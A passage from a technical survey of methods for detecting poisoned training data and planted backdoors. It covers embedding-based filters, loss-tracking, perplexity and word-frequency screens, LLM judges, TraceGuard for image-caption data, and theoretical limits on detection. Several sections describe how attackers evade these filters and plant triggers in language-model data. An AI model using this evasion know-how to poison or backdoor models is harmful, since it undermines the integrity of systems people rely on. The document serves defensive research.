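They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They marked 250 or 500 photographs from one class with a small shape and relabeled them as another class. In their main results, one round of removal left at most 7 poisoned images when there had been 500, and between 0 and 57 when there had been 250. The attack's success rate on the retrained models was within about one percentage point of its rate on a model trained without poison.

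The procedure also removes many clean records. The maintainer does not know which class the attacker chose, so the procedure removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned records from every class. If that maximum is 500, it removes 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them harmless, which is a false positive rate of 14%.

### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Activation clustering, a method by Chen and colleagues, divides each class into two groups instead of ranking its records. It reduces each embedding to ten numbers, then uses the k-means algorithm to assign each record to the nearer of two group centres. This always produces two groups, so someone has to decide whether either is poison.

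The most reliable test was to train another model without the suspicious group and see how it labelled those records. If the group consists of stop signs labelled "speed limit", the new model will mostly classify them as stop signs. Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation. Clean classes split between roughly 50/50 and 70/30, while a poisoned class split according to its share of poison. Chen and colleagues also tried a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, but the scores for clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly.

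The method separated poison from clean data almost perfectly in datasets of digits, road signs and film reviews. However, poison made up at least 10% of each targeted class, which made it far easier to find than 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness of spectral signatures, which can miss poison when the clean records vary most in some other direction. If the first example were stretched so that the clean records had a variance of 100 along the second axis, that axis would have the greatest variance, and the poisoned records at (10, 0) would score zero along it. SPECTRE estimates the spread of the clean records with statistics that a few outliers cannot distort much, then rescales the data so that clean records vary equally in every direction. This reverses the stretching and makes the poison stand out again. The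 final score combines several directions, with more weight on those that still have unusually high variance.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the 125 poisoned images had correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. SPECTRE removed all 125 images, activation clustering removed 17 and spectral signatures removed one.

Hayase and colleagues also showed how easily an attacker can weaken a group by splitting it. With 500 poisoned images that shared one coloured pixel as a trigger, spectral signatures cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. When half of the images used one pixel and half used another, the rate after filtering was still 91%. With 125 poisoned images and a single pixel, spectral signatures removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the attack success rate rose from 63% to 83%. SPECTRE reduced the rate to zero in all three cases.

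The team set every method in these comparisons to remove 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images. No maintainer has this advantage, because the true number is unknown in practice.

### Following each record through training

Embeddings from a finished model show each record's final position, but not how it changed during training. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, which Gao, Peng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes Telltale, a method that tracks the model's error on every training record after each pass through the data. Telltale treats the resulting series of errors as a signal, like a sound recording.

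Telltale discards the early passes, before the model's performance levels off, and uses a small neural network to compress the rest of each series. It then applies a Fourier transform, which describes a signal by the frequencies it contains. Finally, a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups records that lie close together and marks isolated ones as outliers. DBSCAN can put a clean dataset into a single group. When the researchers instead used k-means to force a clean dataset into two groups, they flagged 51% of it.

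The table shows results from photographs, text and audio:

| Test | Poisoned share | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on CIFAR-10 photographs | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Subtle changes to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Backdoor that affects one class in ImageNet-1000, a larger photograph collection | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Misspelled word in film reviews | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
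| Extra word in short questions | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Noise in recordings of spoken digits | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs designed to hide in the embeddings | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| Clean CIFAR-10 photographs | None | Not applicable | 1.24% |

The paper's abstract gives 95.52% as the lowest detection rate and 0.61% as the highest false positive rate. Several of these results are worse than that, but still very good compared with earlier methods. Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two recent detectors, ASSET and CT, both of which need a small set of records known to be clean. On clean CIFAR-10 data, ASSET flagged 37% of the images and CT flagged 6.6%. CT also found only 12% of the correctly labeled poison.

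Precision is still low, however, when poison is rare. With 0.05% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 25 images, Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged about 300 harmless ones, for a precision of around 7%. At the false-positive rate measured on clean photographs, it would flag 1.24 million records in a clean dataset of 100 million.

The photographs designed to hide in the embeddings came from an attack that adds cover records, which contain the trigger but have the correct label. These weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the poison no longer forms a clear group. According to Gao and colleagues, the attack had already evaded spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE. Telltale's success against it is encouraging, but the attack's designers were trying to disguise embeddings, not error signals, and an attacker who targeted Telltale might do better.

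### How much the results depend on the setup

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran both of the 2018 methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, five times at each level of poison. On the X-rays, clustering found more than 99% of the poison and flagged none of the images in a clean dataset. CIFAR-10 gave very different results:

| Poisoned share of CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | Detection rate of clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
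|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

Clustering probably failed when 10% of the dataset was poisoned because Tamang's version, to avoid false positives, flags a group only if it contains no more than 35% of its class. All the poisoned images had the same label, so they made up half of that class and would have exceeded the limit as a group.

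Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the toy example shows a possible reason. If 50 of the 100 records are at (10, 0), the overall average moves to (5, 0), halfway between the groups. Each poisoned record then scores 25 and the clean records average 26, so the scores do not separate the two groups. Both methods therefore depend on poison being a minority of its class.

Source code is another difficult case. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes spectral signatures as harder to apply to code than to images. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried 28 configurations against nine attacks on models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The configuration earlier studies had used was not the best for six of the nine attacks. Against one attack with 5% poison,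 it left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best configuration reduced the rate to 4%.

The best number of directions for scoring records depended on how much of the data was poisoned. With 1% poison, using ten or more directions reduced the average attack success rate to 11%, while using three or fewer left it at 98%. With 5% or 10% poison, fewer directions worked slightly better. A maintainer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned therefore can't tell how many directions to use.

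Le and colleagues also found that a filter's detection rate was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived, with a correlation of only 0.31 across all their tests. The share of remaining records that were clean was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. This makes sense because a filter that removes most of the poison may still leave enough poisoned records to create a backdoor.

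All of these tests used backdoors or other attacks with a definite wrong output. None covered belief manipulation, so it is unclear whether poison of that kind would form a group.

### Rare but legitimate groups

The main source of false positives is data that is unusual for innocent reasons. If the five records at (10, 0) were recipes in a regional dialect, they would get the same score, 90, as poisoned records. The Alan Turing Institute's guidance page *Data Poisoning Detection* lists the loss of legitimate but unusual records as a limitation of this kind of filtering, and adds that it is hard to tell which unusual records are poisoned.

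Some evidence suggests that natural groups within a class cause less trouble than expected. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and their method still removed every poisoned image from it. Chen and colleagues had similar success after combining the digits 7, 8 and 9. They suggest that a classifier does not need to learn the difference between two things with the same label, but must learn the trigger to give poisoned records the wrong label.

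But cats and dogs are both large groups, and the classifier did not need to tell them apart. A language model learns to predict every word, so it has to learn what is distinctive about a dialect, a legal form or a set of football results. Its embeddings therefore probably contain many small, well-separated groups unrelated to poison.

Even image classifiers produce such false alarms. Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data differed only in their random starting point, yet clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in two runs and none in the other three. Tamang suggests that some of the models may have learned natural subgroups, such as near-identical images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many sets of clean images had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets containing backdoor images. Gao and colleagues found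 that about 59% of Telltale's false positives in two tests were images the model had misclassified, which suggests that the method tends to flag atypical examples.

An outlying group can also be worth finding even if nobody planted it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a search for outliers in the image-caption dataset CC3M that found placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available", whose captions still described the original pictures. The search also found a picture of a birthday cake that appeared to act as an accidental trigger in models trained on the data. Neither counts as poison if poison has to be deliberate, but a maintainer would have good reason to remove both.

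The best response to a flagged group is to read part of it before deleting anything. Because the records are already sorted by similarity, a person can read 20 records from each of 200 groups in about 67 hours, at one minute per record. A shared phrase that always appears with a wrong label is strong evidence of a backdoor, while a shared dialect is not. Reading will not reveal poison like the number lists in the German experiment, which look harmless even side by side.

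### Training a trial model before release

All of these methods need a model trained on the suspect data, unlike filters that rely on existing models. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Class labels | Clean reference data | Assumed amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Activation clustering | Yes | No, but it helps in setting a threshold | Only when judging groups by size |
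| SPECTRE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Telltale | No | No | No |

Web text has no class labels. A maintainer could use topics instead, such as the 40 that Marin's pipeline assigns, but poison spread across many topics would make up a smaller share of each.

A trial is most practical for fine-tuning data. With two million records, a maintainer can fine-tune a small open model on the full dataset, save an embedding for each record and look for small groups far from the rest. It makes sense to plant a known backdoor in the trial copy first. If the model does not learn the backdoor, or the method does not find it, the absence of other suspicious groups is only weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

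Pretraining data is harder to check this way because the maintainer cannot save money by training on a small sample. A random 1% of a dataset with 250 poisoned records would contain only two or three of them, too few for the model to learn the backdoor, so they would not form a group. Training on the full dataset is expensive even with a small model. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the Olmo 3 estimate of $2.75 million for 32 billion parameters implies about $86,000 for one billion, almost eight times the cost of the web filters.

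Telltale is also poorly suited to pretraining data because language models usually train on most web pages only once or a few times. Most of its CIFAR-10 tests used 120 passes through the data, and one used 400. A maintainer could save copies of the model during training and measure each one's error on every record, but this would add a great deal of computation, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

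A small model's results may also not apply to a larger one, though some evidence is reassuring. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues worked at every model size, and Telltale detected about 99% or more of the poison with three sizes of image model. But while the usual configuration of the filter tested by Le and colleagues completely stopped a fixed-trigger attack in their main tests, the trigger still worked every time after filtering when they switched to a newer code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. A small model may also be unable to learn a complicated behaviour that a larger one could, such as misusing a software tool under certain conditions.

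What a trial finds also depends on the other data included in it. A trial on only the German experiment's suspicious lists would have found no backdoor, because clean lists were needed to activate it. A developer might add those clean lists long after the maintainer's trial.

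## Screening for poison with existing models

A maintainer can also score records with existing models, or count words, without training anything on the suspect data. This usually takes far less compute than a trial run, but the maintainer has to guess in advance what poison looks like. Each filter measures one property, such as rare words, unnatural phrasing or a caption that does not fit its image, and misses poison that lacks that property.

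### Word frequencies

If an attacker uses a made-up word as a trigger, that word has to appear in many of the poisoned records. A word-frequency filter counts each word in the suspect dataset and divides that count by the word's count in a similar dataset that the maintainer trusts. Suppose "fertiliser" appears 40 times in both datasets, while "zarnwick" appears 200 times in the suspect dataset and never in the trusted one. The ratio for "fertiliser" is 1. For "zarnwick", the filter replaces the zero count with 1 to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a ratio of 200. The filter flags records that contain words with high ratios.

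Draganov and colleagues tried this on a published attack that inserts the word "BadMagick" into instructions. For comparison, they used Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and set the threshold to flag 5% of a different clean collection. The filter caught every record with the trigger and flagged none of the others. It also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset of short answers.

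The filter fails when the poison is a topic rather than a word. Another of the team's tests used records about Israeli dishes, taken from research on how narrow training data can change a model's behaviour more broadly. The filter found none of them, even in a stronger version that used clean data of the same kind for comparison. It can also flag records because of their formatting. In a dataset whose poison contained no telltale words, it flagged a short program that prints "Hello World" and a one-sentence biography of Mark Twain.

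This filter works better on fine-tuning data than on web text. A large web crawl contains many usernames, product names and typos that appear a few hundred times in one release and never in another, so a made-up trigger in 250 documents would probably be hard to distinguish from them.

### Perplexity

Perplexity can reveal unnatural text even if no single word repeats. A language model reads the record and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is:

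(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.83. Adding a nonsense token with a probability of 0.0001 raises it to 14.5, so a filter that flags high perplexity could easily catch a short record with a strange trigger. But in a record of 500 equally predictable tokens, the same nonsense token would raise the perplexity only to 2.87. The filter should therefore work best on poison like the gibberish documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which contained hundreds of random tokens.

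It does badly on fluent poison. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets that also raise a model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them. The team then used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of the poisoned inputs and an equal number of clean ones. The table shows how much of the poison a filter would catch if it could flag at most 5% of the clean inputs:

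| Poisoned records | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with a changed style of answer label | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% | 0.414 |
| Social media posts about AI, all labelled "negative" | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% | 0.098 |
| Harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses, answered with a refusal | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% | 0.084 |

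The filter caught fewer poisoned records than flagging 5% of the records at random would have. The poisoned inputs were less surprising than the clean ones, so the filter ranked them as the safest. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help. Reversing the ranking changes the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.916.

Reversing the perplexity filter has two problems. First, in both the health questions and the posts about AI, the attack used inputs that were already about the chosen topic and changed only the answers. The input's perplexity could therefore reveal the topic but not the poisoning, and a reversed filter might just collect posts about AI. Second, low perplexity is typical of clear, well-edited writing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), which tested perplexity filters on documents that language models look up to answer questions, found that a reversed filter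 would penalise the most reliable genuine passages in one of its three collections. In another, the poisoned passages averaged a perplexity of 12.2 and the clean ones 29.0, but the clean ones varied so much that the AUROC was only 0.548.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to read records and decide which to flag. It can respond to what a record means, so it does not need a rare word or an awkward sentence to detect poison. Draganov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-mini up to 1,000 records from a dataset and asked it to list any suspicious themes. The model then went through the whole dataset and removed the records that matched those themes.

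This judge also caught every "BadMagick" record, but it flagged 6.0% of the other records in that test and 7.8% of the clean dataset. According to Draganov and colleagues, the extra records flagged in the "BadMagick" test lacked the trigger but still showed bad behaviour, so a maintainer might want to remove some of them anyway. Other flags are harder to defend. In one dataset, the judge removed a request for a random six-character password and a headline about a famous actor's death.

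The first step works poorly when poison is rare. If a fine-tuning dataset of two million records contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no poisoned records about 88% of the time. The judge would then have no examples from which to identify the theme.

A judge does much better when it is given a description of the attack. With one, it found all the poisoned records about Israeli dishes and flagged no clean ones. In another test, the team hid coded messages in the answers to 1,035 harmless multiple-choice questions and mixed them with 1,035 ordinary ones. GPT-5, given the code, removed every coded record and kept all the rest. A judge could therefore be very useful for cleaning up after a known attack, but a maintainer screening a new dataset rarely has a description to give it.

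*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested a judge model for screening datasets that developers build from users' contributions. The attacker submits ordinary maths problems with answers, along with requests such as "Please provide a question about linear algebra", each answered with one of those problems. A model trained on the mixture becomes more likely to reveal questions that other users contributed. With 50 poisoned records, one model reproduced 8.8% of those questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

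They mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones and tried four filters. They report the results as F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 ranges from 0, for a filter that finds no poison, to 1, for a perfect filter. It is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a filter that finds only 1% of the poison has an F1 of about 0.02, even if all its flags are correct.

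The best result was an F1 of 0.378, from CVDD applied only to the responses. CVDD learns what normal text looks like from the records it screens, so it is not entirely ready-made. It found 38.8% of the poison with a precision of 36.9%, probably because some of the poisoned responses were questions instead of answers. When applied only to the instructions, it found no poison. The other two anomaly detectors did much worse, and half of the ten combinations of filter and text found no poison. The researchers also helped the three anomaly detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the records, roughly the true share of poison.

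The LLM judge rated each record on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. It found 4.1% of the poison with a precision of 1.7%, slightly below the precision of about 1.9% that random flagging would have had. Its F1 was 0.024. This is unsurprising, because a correct maths problem deserves a good rating on all of those criteria.

A judge that rates quality can approve poison attached to useful material. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 worked solutions in which 10 poisoned ones made a model recommend a fictional textbook in about 79% of its answers on where to learn organic chemistry. Training on this dataset still raised the model's scores on three maths and science tests by at least 11 percentage points. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that a safety check is also insufficient if it detects only overtly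 harmful content.

### Comparing an image with its caption

In image-text datasets, unlike plain text, each record can be checked for whether its image and text match. The usual tool is CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder converts its input into an embedding. OpenAI trained the two encoders together, so a picture of a casserole and the words "a baked casserole" get similar embeddings.

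The filter measures the match by cosine similarity. It scales each embedding to a length of 1, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. For an image at (0.8, 0.6) and a caption at (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. If the caption is at (−0.6, 0.8) instead, it is 0. The filter flags the pairs with the lowest similarities.

This works when the attacker gives an image an obviously wrong caption. When Li and colleagues ran the filter on an attack that ties chosen pictures to the wrong label, it found all of the poison but also flagged 4.8% of the clean pairs. It found none of the poison from Shadowcast, an attack that uses plausible image-caption pairs to make a model confuse one concept with another.

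The team also tested VDC, which checks whether the text fits the picture using a language model that can interpret images. VDC flagged 14% of the Shadowcast poison but 23% of the clean pairs. Both filters evaluate each pair separately, so an attacker can get past them by making every pair believable.

### How TraceGuard scores records

Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, looks for relationships between records. They reason that a small group of poisoned records can change a model only if many of them push it in the same direction, so those records must have something in common, such as a phrase, an image pattern or a false link between two concepts. This argument does not guarantee that the shared feature will show up in the embeddings, but an experiment supports it. When the team weakened five attacks without changing the number of poisoned records, those records looked more like clean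 ones.

The method starts with CLIP's two encoders. They are frozen, meaning that nobody trains them on the suspect data. For each record, TraceGuard finds the ten others with the most similar images and, separately, the ten with the most similar text. It then checks whether the neighbours in one space are also close in the other, which Li and colleagues call Neighbor Support. From image to text, the formula is:

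*S*(*i*) = (1/*k*) × the sum of *t*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ over the *k* records *j* with the images closest to record *i*

Here *t* is a record's text embedding, scaled to a length of 1, and the dot stands for cosine similarity. Take three photographs of casseroles, one of which has the wrong caption, and set *k* to 1 so that each record has one neighbour:

| Record and caption | Image embedding | Text embedding | Closest image | Neighbor Support |
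|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "baked pasta casserole" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | B | 0.96 |
| B, "casserole with melted cheese" | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96, 0.28) | A | 0.96 |
| C, "red sports car" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | B | 0.28 |

For record C, the closest image is B, and the similarity of their captions is (0 × 0.96) + (1 × 0.28), or 0.28. The low score means that similar pictures have different captions. TraceGuard also runs the calculation from text to image. In a large dataset, the captions most like C's would belong to photographs of cars, so C would score low in that direction too. An innocent captioning mistake would get the same scores, and for this reason TraceGuard uses four more measurements:

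- **Image-Text Support Gap** subtracts Neighbor Support from the neighbours' similarity in the space where TraceGuard found them. The images of B and C have a similarity of 0.94, so C's gap from image to text is 0.66. The gap for A is zero. TraceGuard keeps the larger of the two directions.
- **Neighbor Disagreement** takes two steps from a record, first to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours. It repeats this in the opposite order and measures how much the two sets of destinations differ.
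- **Text-Span Frequency** looks at every short phrase in a record's text and reports the share of the dataset that contains the most common one. A repeated target phrase would raise this figure, but so would a stock phrase such as "a photo of".
- **Text-Span Erasure Gain** deletes each phrase in turn and recalculates Neighbor Support from image to text. If a caption scores 0.7, and 0.9 without the words "as seen on Quorvex", the gain is 0.2. A large gain means that one phrase makes an otherwise normal caption unusual.

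No single measurement is enough to screen for every attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, Neighbor Disagreement alone detected 90% of the Shadowcast poison, and phrase frequency detected all the poison from an attack with a repeated trigger word. The best of the six measurements detected only 28% of the poison from an attack called BadCLIP.

### How TraceGuard decides what to remove

The six measurements have different scales, so TraceGuard ranks the records on each measurement, then builds five new rankings from the results. The first uses both directions of Neighbor Support. The next two pair the effect of deleting a phrase with either phrase frequency or the support gap, and use the more suspicious result of each pair. The fourth uses Neighbor Disagreement alone, and the last uses each record's most suspicious result on any measurement.

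Each record then gets an agreement count from 0 to 5, the number of rankings in which it falls in the top 10%. Averaging the six measurements instead worked much worse. In a test on five attacks, it left attack success rates of 24% to 100%, compared with 0% to 3.2% for the full method, even though both removed the same number of records.

TraceGuard does not know how much of the data is poisoned, so it also has to choose how much to remove. It starts from the ranking whose top records have the strongest support from the other rankings, and considers cutting off the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70%. For each share *p*, it calculates the contrast *c*, which is the average agreement count above the cut minus the average below it. It rejects any cut with a contrast below 1 and picks the one with the highest value of *p* × (*c* − 2). The following figures are invented:

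| Share above the cut | Average count above | Average count below | Contrast | *p* × (*c* − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.02 |

Here TraceGuard would choose the top 10% as its first set of suspects. It then looks for phrases common in this set but rare in the rest of the dataset. If it finds one, it builds an alternative set from every record that contains the phrase, including records outside the top 10%. It can also build a smaller set if one of the measurements drops sharply just below the top few records. Finally, it removes whichever acceptable set has the greatest contrast in agreement counts.

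This second look raised the detection rate for MP-Nav, another attack that links two concepts, from 5% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### What TraceGuard catches and misses

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attacks. The table gives the averages and four individual results, with the detection rate first and the false positive rate second:

| Attack | Image-caption similarity | VDC | TraceGuard |
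|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen images tied to the wrong label | 100% / 4.8% | 32.0% / 31.0% | 100% / 4.8% |
| Plausible pairs that confuse two concepts (Shadowcast) | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 100% / 7.4% |
| Ordinary trigger word with slightly altered images | 9.1% / 4.8% | 74.7% / 65.5% | 100% / 5.3% |
| Poisoned captions (ToxicTextCLIP) | 93.7% / 4.1% | 93.8% / 31.1% | 91.3% / 4.1% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

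TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poison in every test. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack worked no more than 1% of the time on a model trained on the filtered data. The benefit came from choosing the right records, since removing the same number at random left the success rate of an attack called BadCLIP++ at 89%, compared with 4% for TraceGuard.

These results are much better than those of the other filters, but a high detection rate did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, yet the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, the team removed only the poisoned records TraceGuard found and kept all the clean ones. The attack still worked 79% of the time. Removing the remaining poison reduced this to 1.6%.

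Performance also depended heavily on the dataset. In the main test of BadCLIP++, poison made up about 0.3% of the records and TraceGuard found all of it. After the team rebuilt the dataset with new samples of clean and poisoned records, TraceGuard failed completely at shares below 5%, although it still removed 10% of the records each time. At a share of 20%, it again found all the poison. The small share of poison was therefore not the only reason for the failure, and a maintainer has no obvious way to tell which result to expect.

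The choice of encoder matters just as much. With one version of CLIP, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison and none of the poison from an attack called C². With another version, it found 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison and 99.6% of the C² poison. A maintainer could run several encoders and remove every record that any of them flags, but this would also discard more clean data.

TraceGuard can miss an attack when a dataset contains several, because it selects a single set of records to remove. In a mixture of four attacks, it found at least 90% of the poison from three of them and less than 1% from the fourth. Attackers who know how TraceGuard works can sometimes evade it, though the changes they make often weaken the attack.

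On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard removed between 5% and 10% of the records when they came from one source and 20% when they came from four. It always removes something, because it falls back on a small set of suspect records when it finds no clear contrast.

The method is practical for datasets of moderate size. With about 592,000 image-text pairs, encoding and initial scoring took 79 to 107 minutes, depending on the encoder, and the remaining steps took about two hours. Encoding and scoring time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records, so this stage alone would take seven to ten months on the same equipment for the 2.3 billion pairs in LAION-2B-en. Many machines could share the work by checking separate batches of a million pairs, but if 250 poisoned pairs were scattered across 2,300 batches, a batch would rarely contain enough of them to show a shared pattern.

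## Whether poison can be detected in general

Every detector described so far assumes something about poison, for example that poisoned records form a group or share a phrase, and an attacker can evade the detector by making poison that violates the assumption. Theoretical work suggests that better engineering won't remove this weakness, because no detector can find every kind of poison without assuming something. Other theorems show that detection is possible when a maintainer knows enough about the attack or the clean data.

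### Planted and natural patterns

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT, makes the case in three steps:

1. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label. A feature is any yes-or-no property of a record, such as whether a photograph shows a hat.
2. Natural data also contain features that predict labels and that people can use as triggers.
3. Nobody has a precise description of which images occur naturally and how often, so nothing in the data marks one feature as planted and another as natural.

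If all three hold, a detector has to assume something about the poison or the clean data before it can tell them apart.

There is good evidence that triggers can occur naturally, without anyone planting them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ImageNet label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". The MIT team also planted a trigger that looks natural, by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's cats without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to label other pictures "cat" if they included a hat.

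Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cats, 50 of them in hats. The owners may have thought the hats were funny, or an attacker may have put them on the cats to create a trigger. These two cases differ only in intent, which the files don't record, so the files are identical and any detector gives the same answer in both. Flagging the hats is a false alarm in the first case, and not flagging them misses the attack in the second. Averaged over the two cases, the detector does no better than random guessing.

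A maintainer could remove the hats in both cases, since the trigger works equally well in each. But the same policy would remove antlers from pictures of deer, and a model needs many such features to perform its task.

Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by what they assume, and gave a way for each assumption to fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records separate inside a trained model | An attacker designs poison that blends in |
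| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat is neither small nor fixed in shape |
| Poisoned records do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Some poison with correct labels does improve it |
| Every feature a model needs appears in more records than an attacker can poison | Many useful features are rare |

The last assumption makes it possible to prove that a defence will stop every attack below a certain size. In practice, such proofs cover only a small number of poisoned records if the model is to stay accurate.

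### A proof about arbitrary attacks

The hats show that one pair of datasets can defeat any detector. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a more general result, under these assumptions:

- Each record in a clean dataset is an independent draw from one probability distribution. In a poisoned dataset, each record comes from a second distribution with some fixed probability, and from the clean one otherwise.
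- A fair coin decides whether the dataset is clean or poisoned. The detector's error is the average of its error rates in the two cases.
- The clean and poison distributions can be any pair that are at least 1 − *β* apart, where *β* is a fixed number above zero. The distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.
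- One detector must work for every such pair. It may know the clean distribution exactly, but it doesn't know the poison distribution.

If the number of possible records is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error below 50%, however large the dataset. If the number is finite, a guaranteed error of *α* requires a dataset of at least roughly √(*β* × the number of possible records × ln(1/2*α*)).

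The proof works like the birthday problem. Suppose there are a trillion possible records, all equally likely in clean data, and *β* is 0.001. The attacker picks a billion of them at random, keeps the list secret and draws poison only from that list. The two distributions are 0.999 apart, which is almost the maximum. But each poisoned record looks like any other, and the only sign of the list is that records repeat more often than in clean data. Even if all 1,000 records in a dataset are poison, the chance of any repeat is about one in 2,000, so the detector's error is at least 49.9%. With 100,000 poisoned records, there would be about five repeats, which a detector could notice.

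Real records have far more than a trillion possible values. For an error of 10% with the same *β*, the formula requires at least 10¹¹⁶ records for black-and-white images of handwritten digits and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10 photographs. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it requires only about 60.

Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is possible when a record can take few enough values. With ten possible values and 5% poison, a detector that knows the clean distribution can get its error below 10% using about 106,000 records. It compares how often each value appears with how often it should appear in clean data.

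The impossibility result holds even when the detector is given the exact clean distribution, so collecting more clean examples does not weaken it. Giving the detector the poison distribution as well does help, because it then only has to determine which of two known distributions fits the data better. LLM judges likewise did much better when given a description of the attack.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because the proof doesn't require an attack to plant any behaviour in the trained model. Even a random list of ordinary records counts as an attack. Pichler and colleagues also say that detectors can still work in specific situations.

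In a smaller example from the same paper, the attack does change the model. The detector projects 150 two-dimensional records onto a line and tests whether the projected values have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can move half of the records and flip their labels without changing that distribution, so the test doesn't detect the attack even though it shifts the classifier's decision boundary.

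### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues accept their own argument and make a new assumption, that the trigger is stronger than any other feature in the dataset that appears in the same number of records. They thereby drop the condition that a maintainer knows nothing about the attack. They reason that a stronger feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

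A feature's strength is how much adding one more training record with that feature changes the model's output on records that have it. Adding a photograph of a rare dog breed improves the model's accuracy on that breed a lot, while adding one more picture containing grass barely changes its output on pictures with grass.

To estimate strength without knowing which feature to look for, the team trained 100,000 small models, usually on random halves of the dataset. From the results, they estimated how much training on any one record helps a model give another record its assigned label. A feature's strength is roughly the average help its records get from one another minus the average help they get from all other records. If poisoned records get an average of 0.9 from one another and 0.1 from clean records, the trigger's strength is about 0.8.

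The detector then looks for the group of records with the greatest strength. The team proved that this group is exactly the set of records with the trigger, provided that the assumption holds and the weights are accurate enough. Finding this group exactly is too slow, since a commercial solver needed several days for a simplified version of the problem. The practical detector starts from random groups and swaps records in and out as long as this improves the total. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gives high scores to records that keep appearing in the results. The maintainer removes the 10% of records with the highest scores.

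The team tested this on eight attacks against CIFAR-10. The table shows results for four of them, measured as accuracy on images with the trigger. A model unaffected by the trigger would score about 86%. ISPL is an earlier method that assumes poison does not improve accuracy on clean data.

| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
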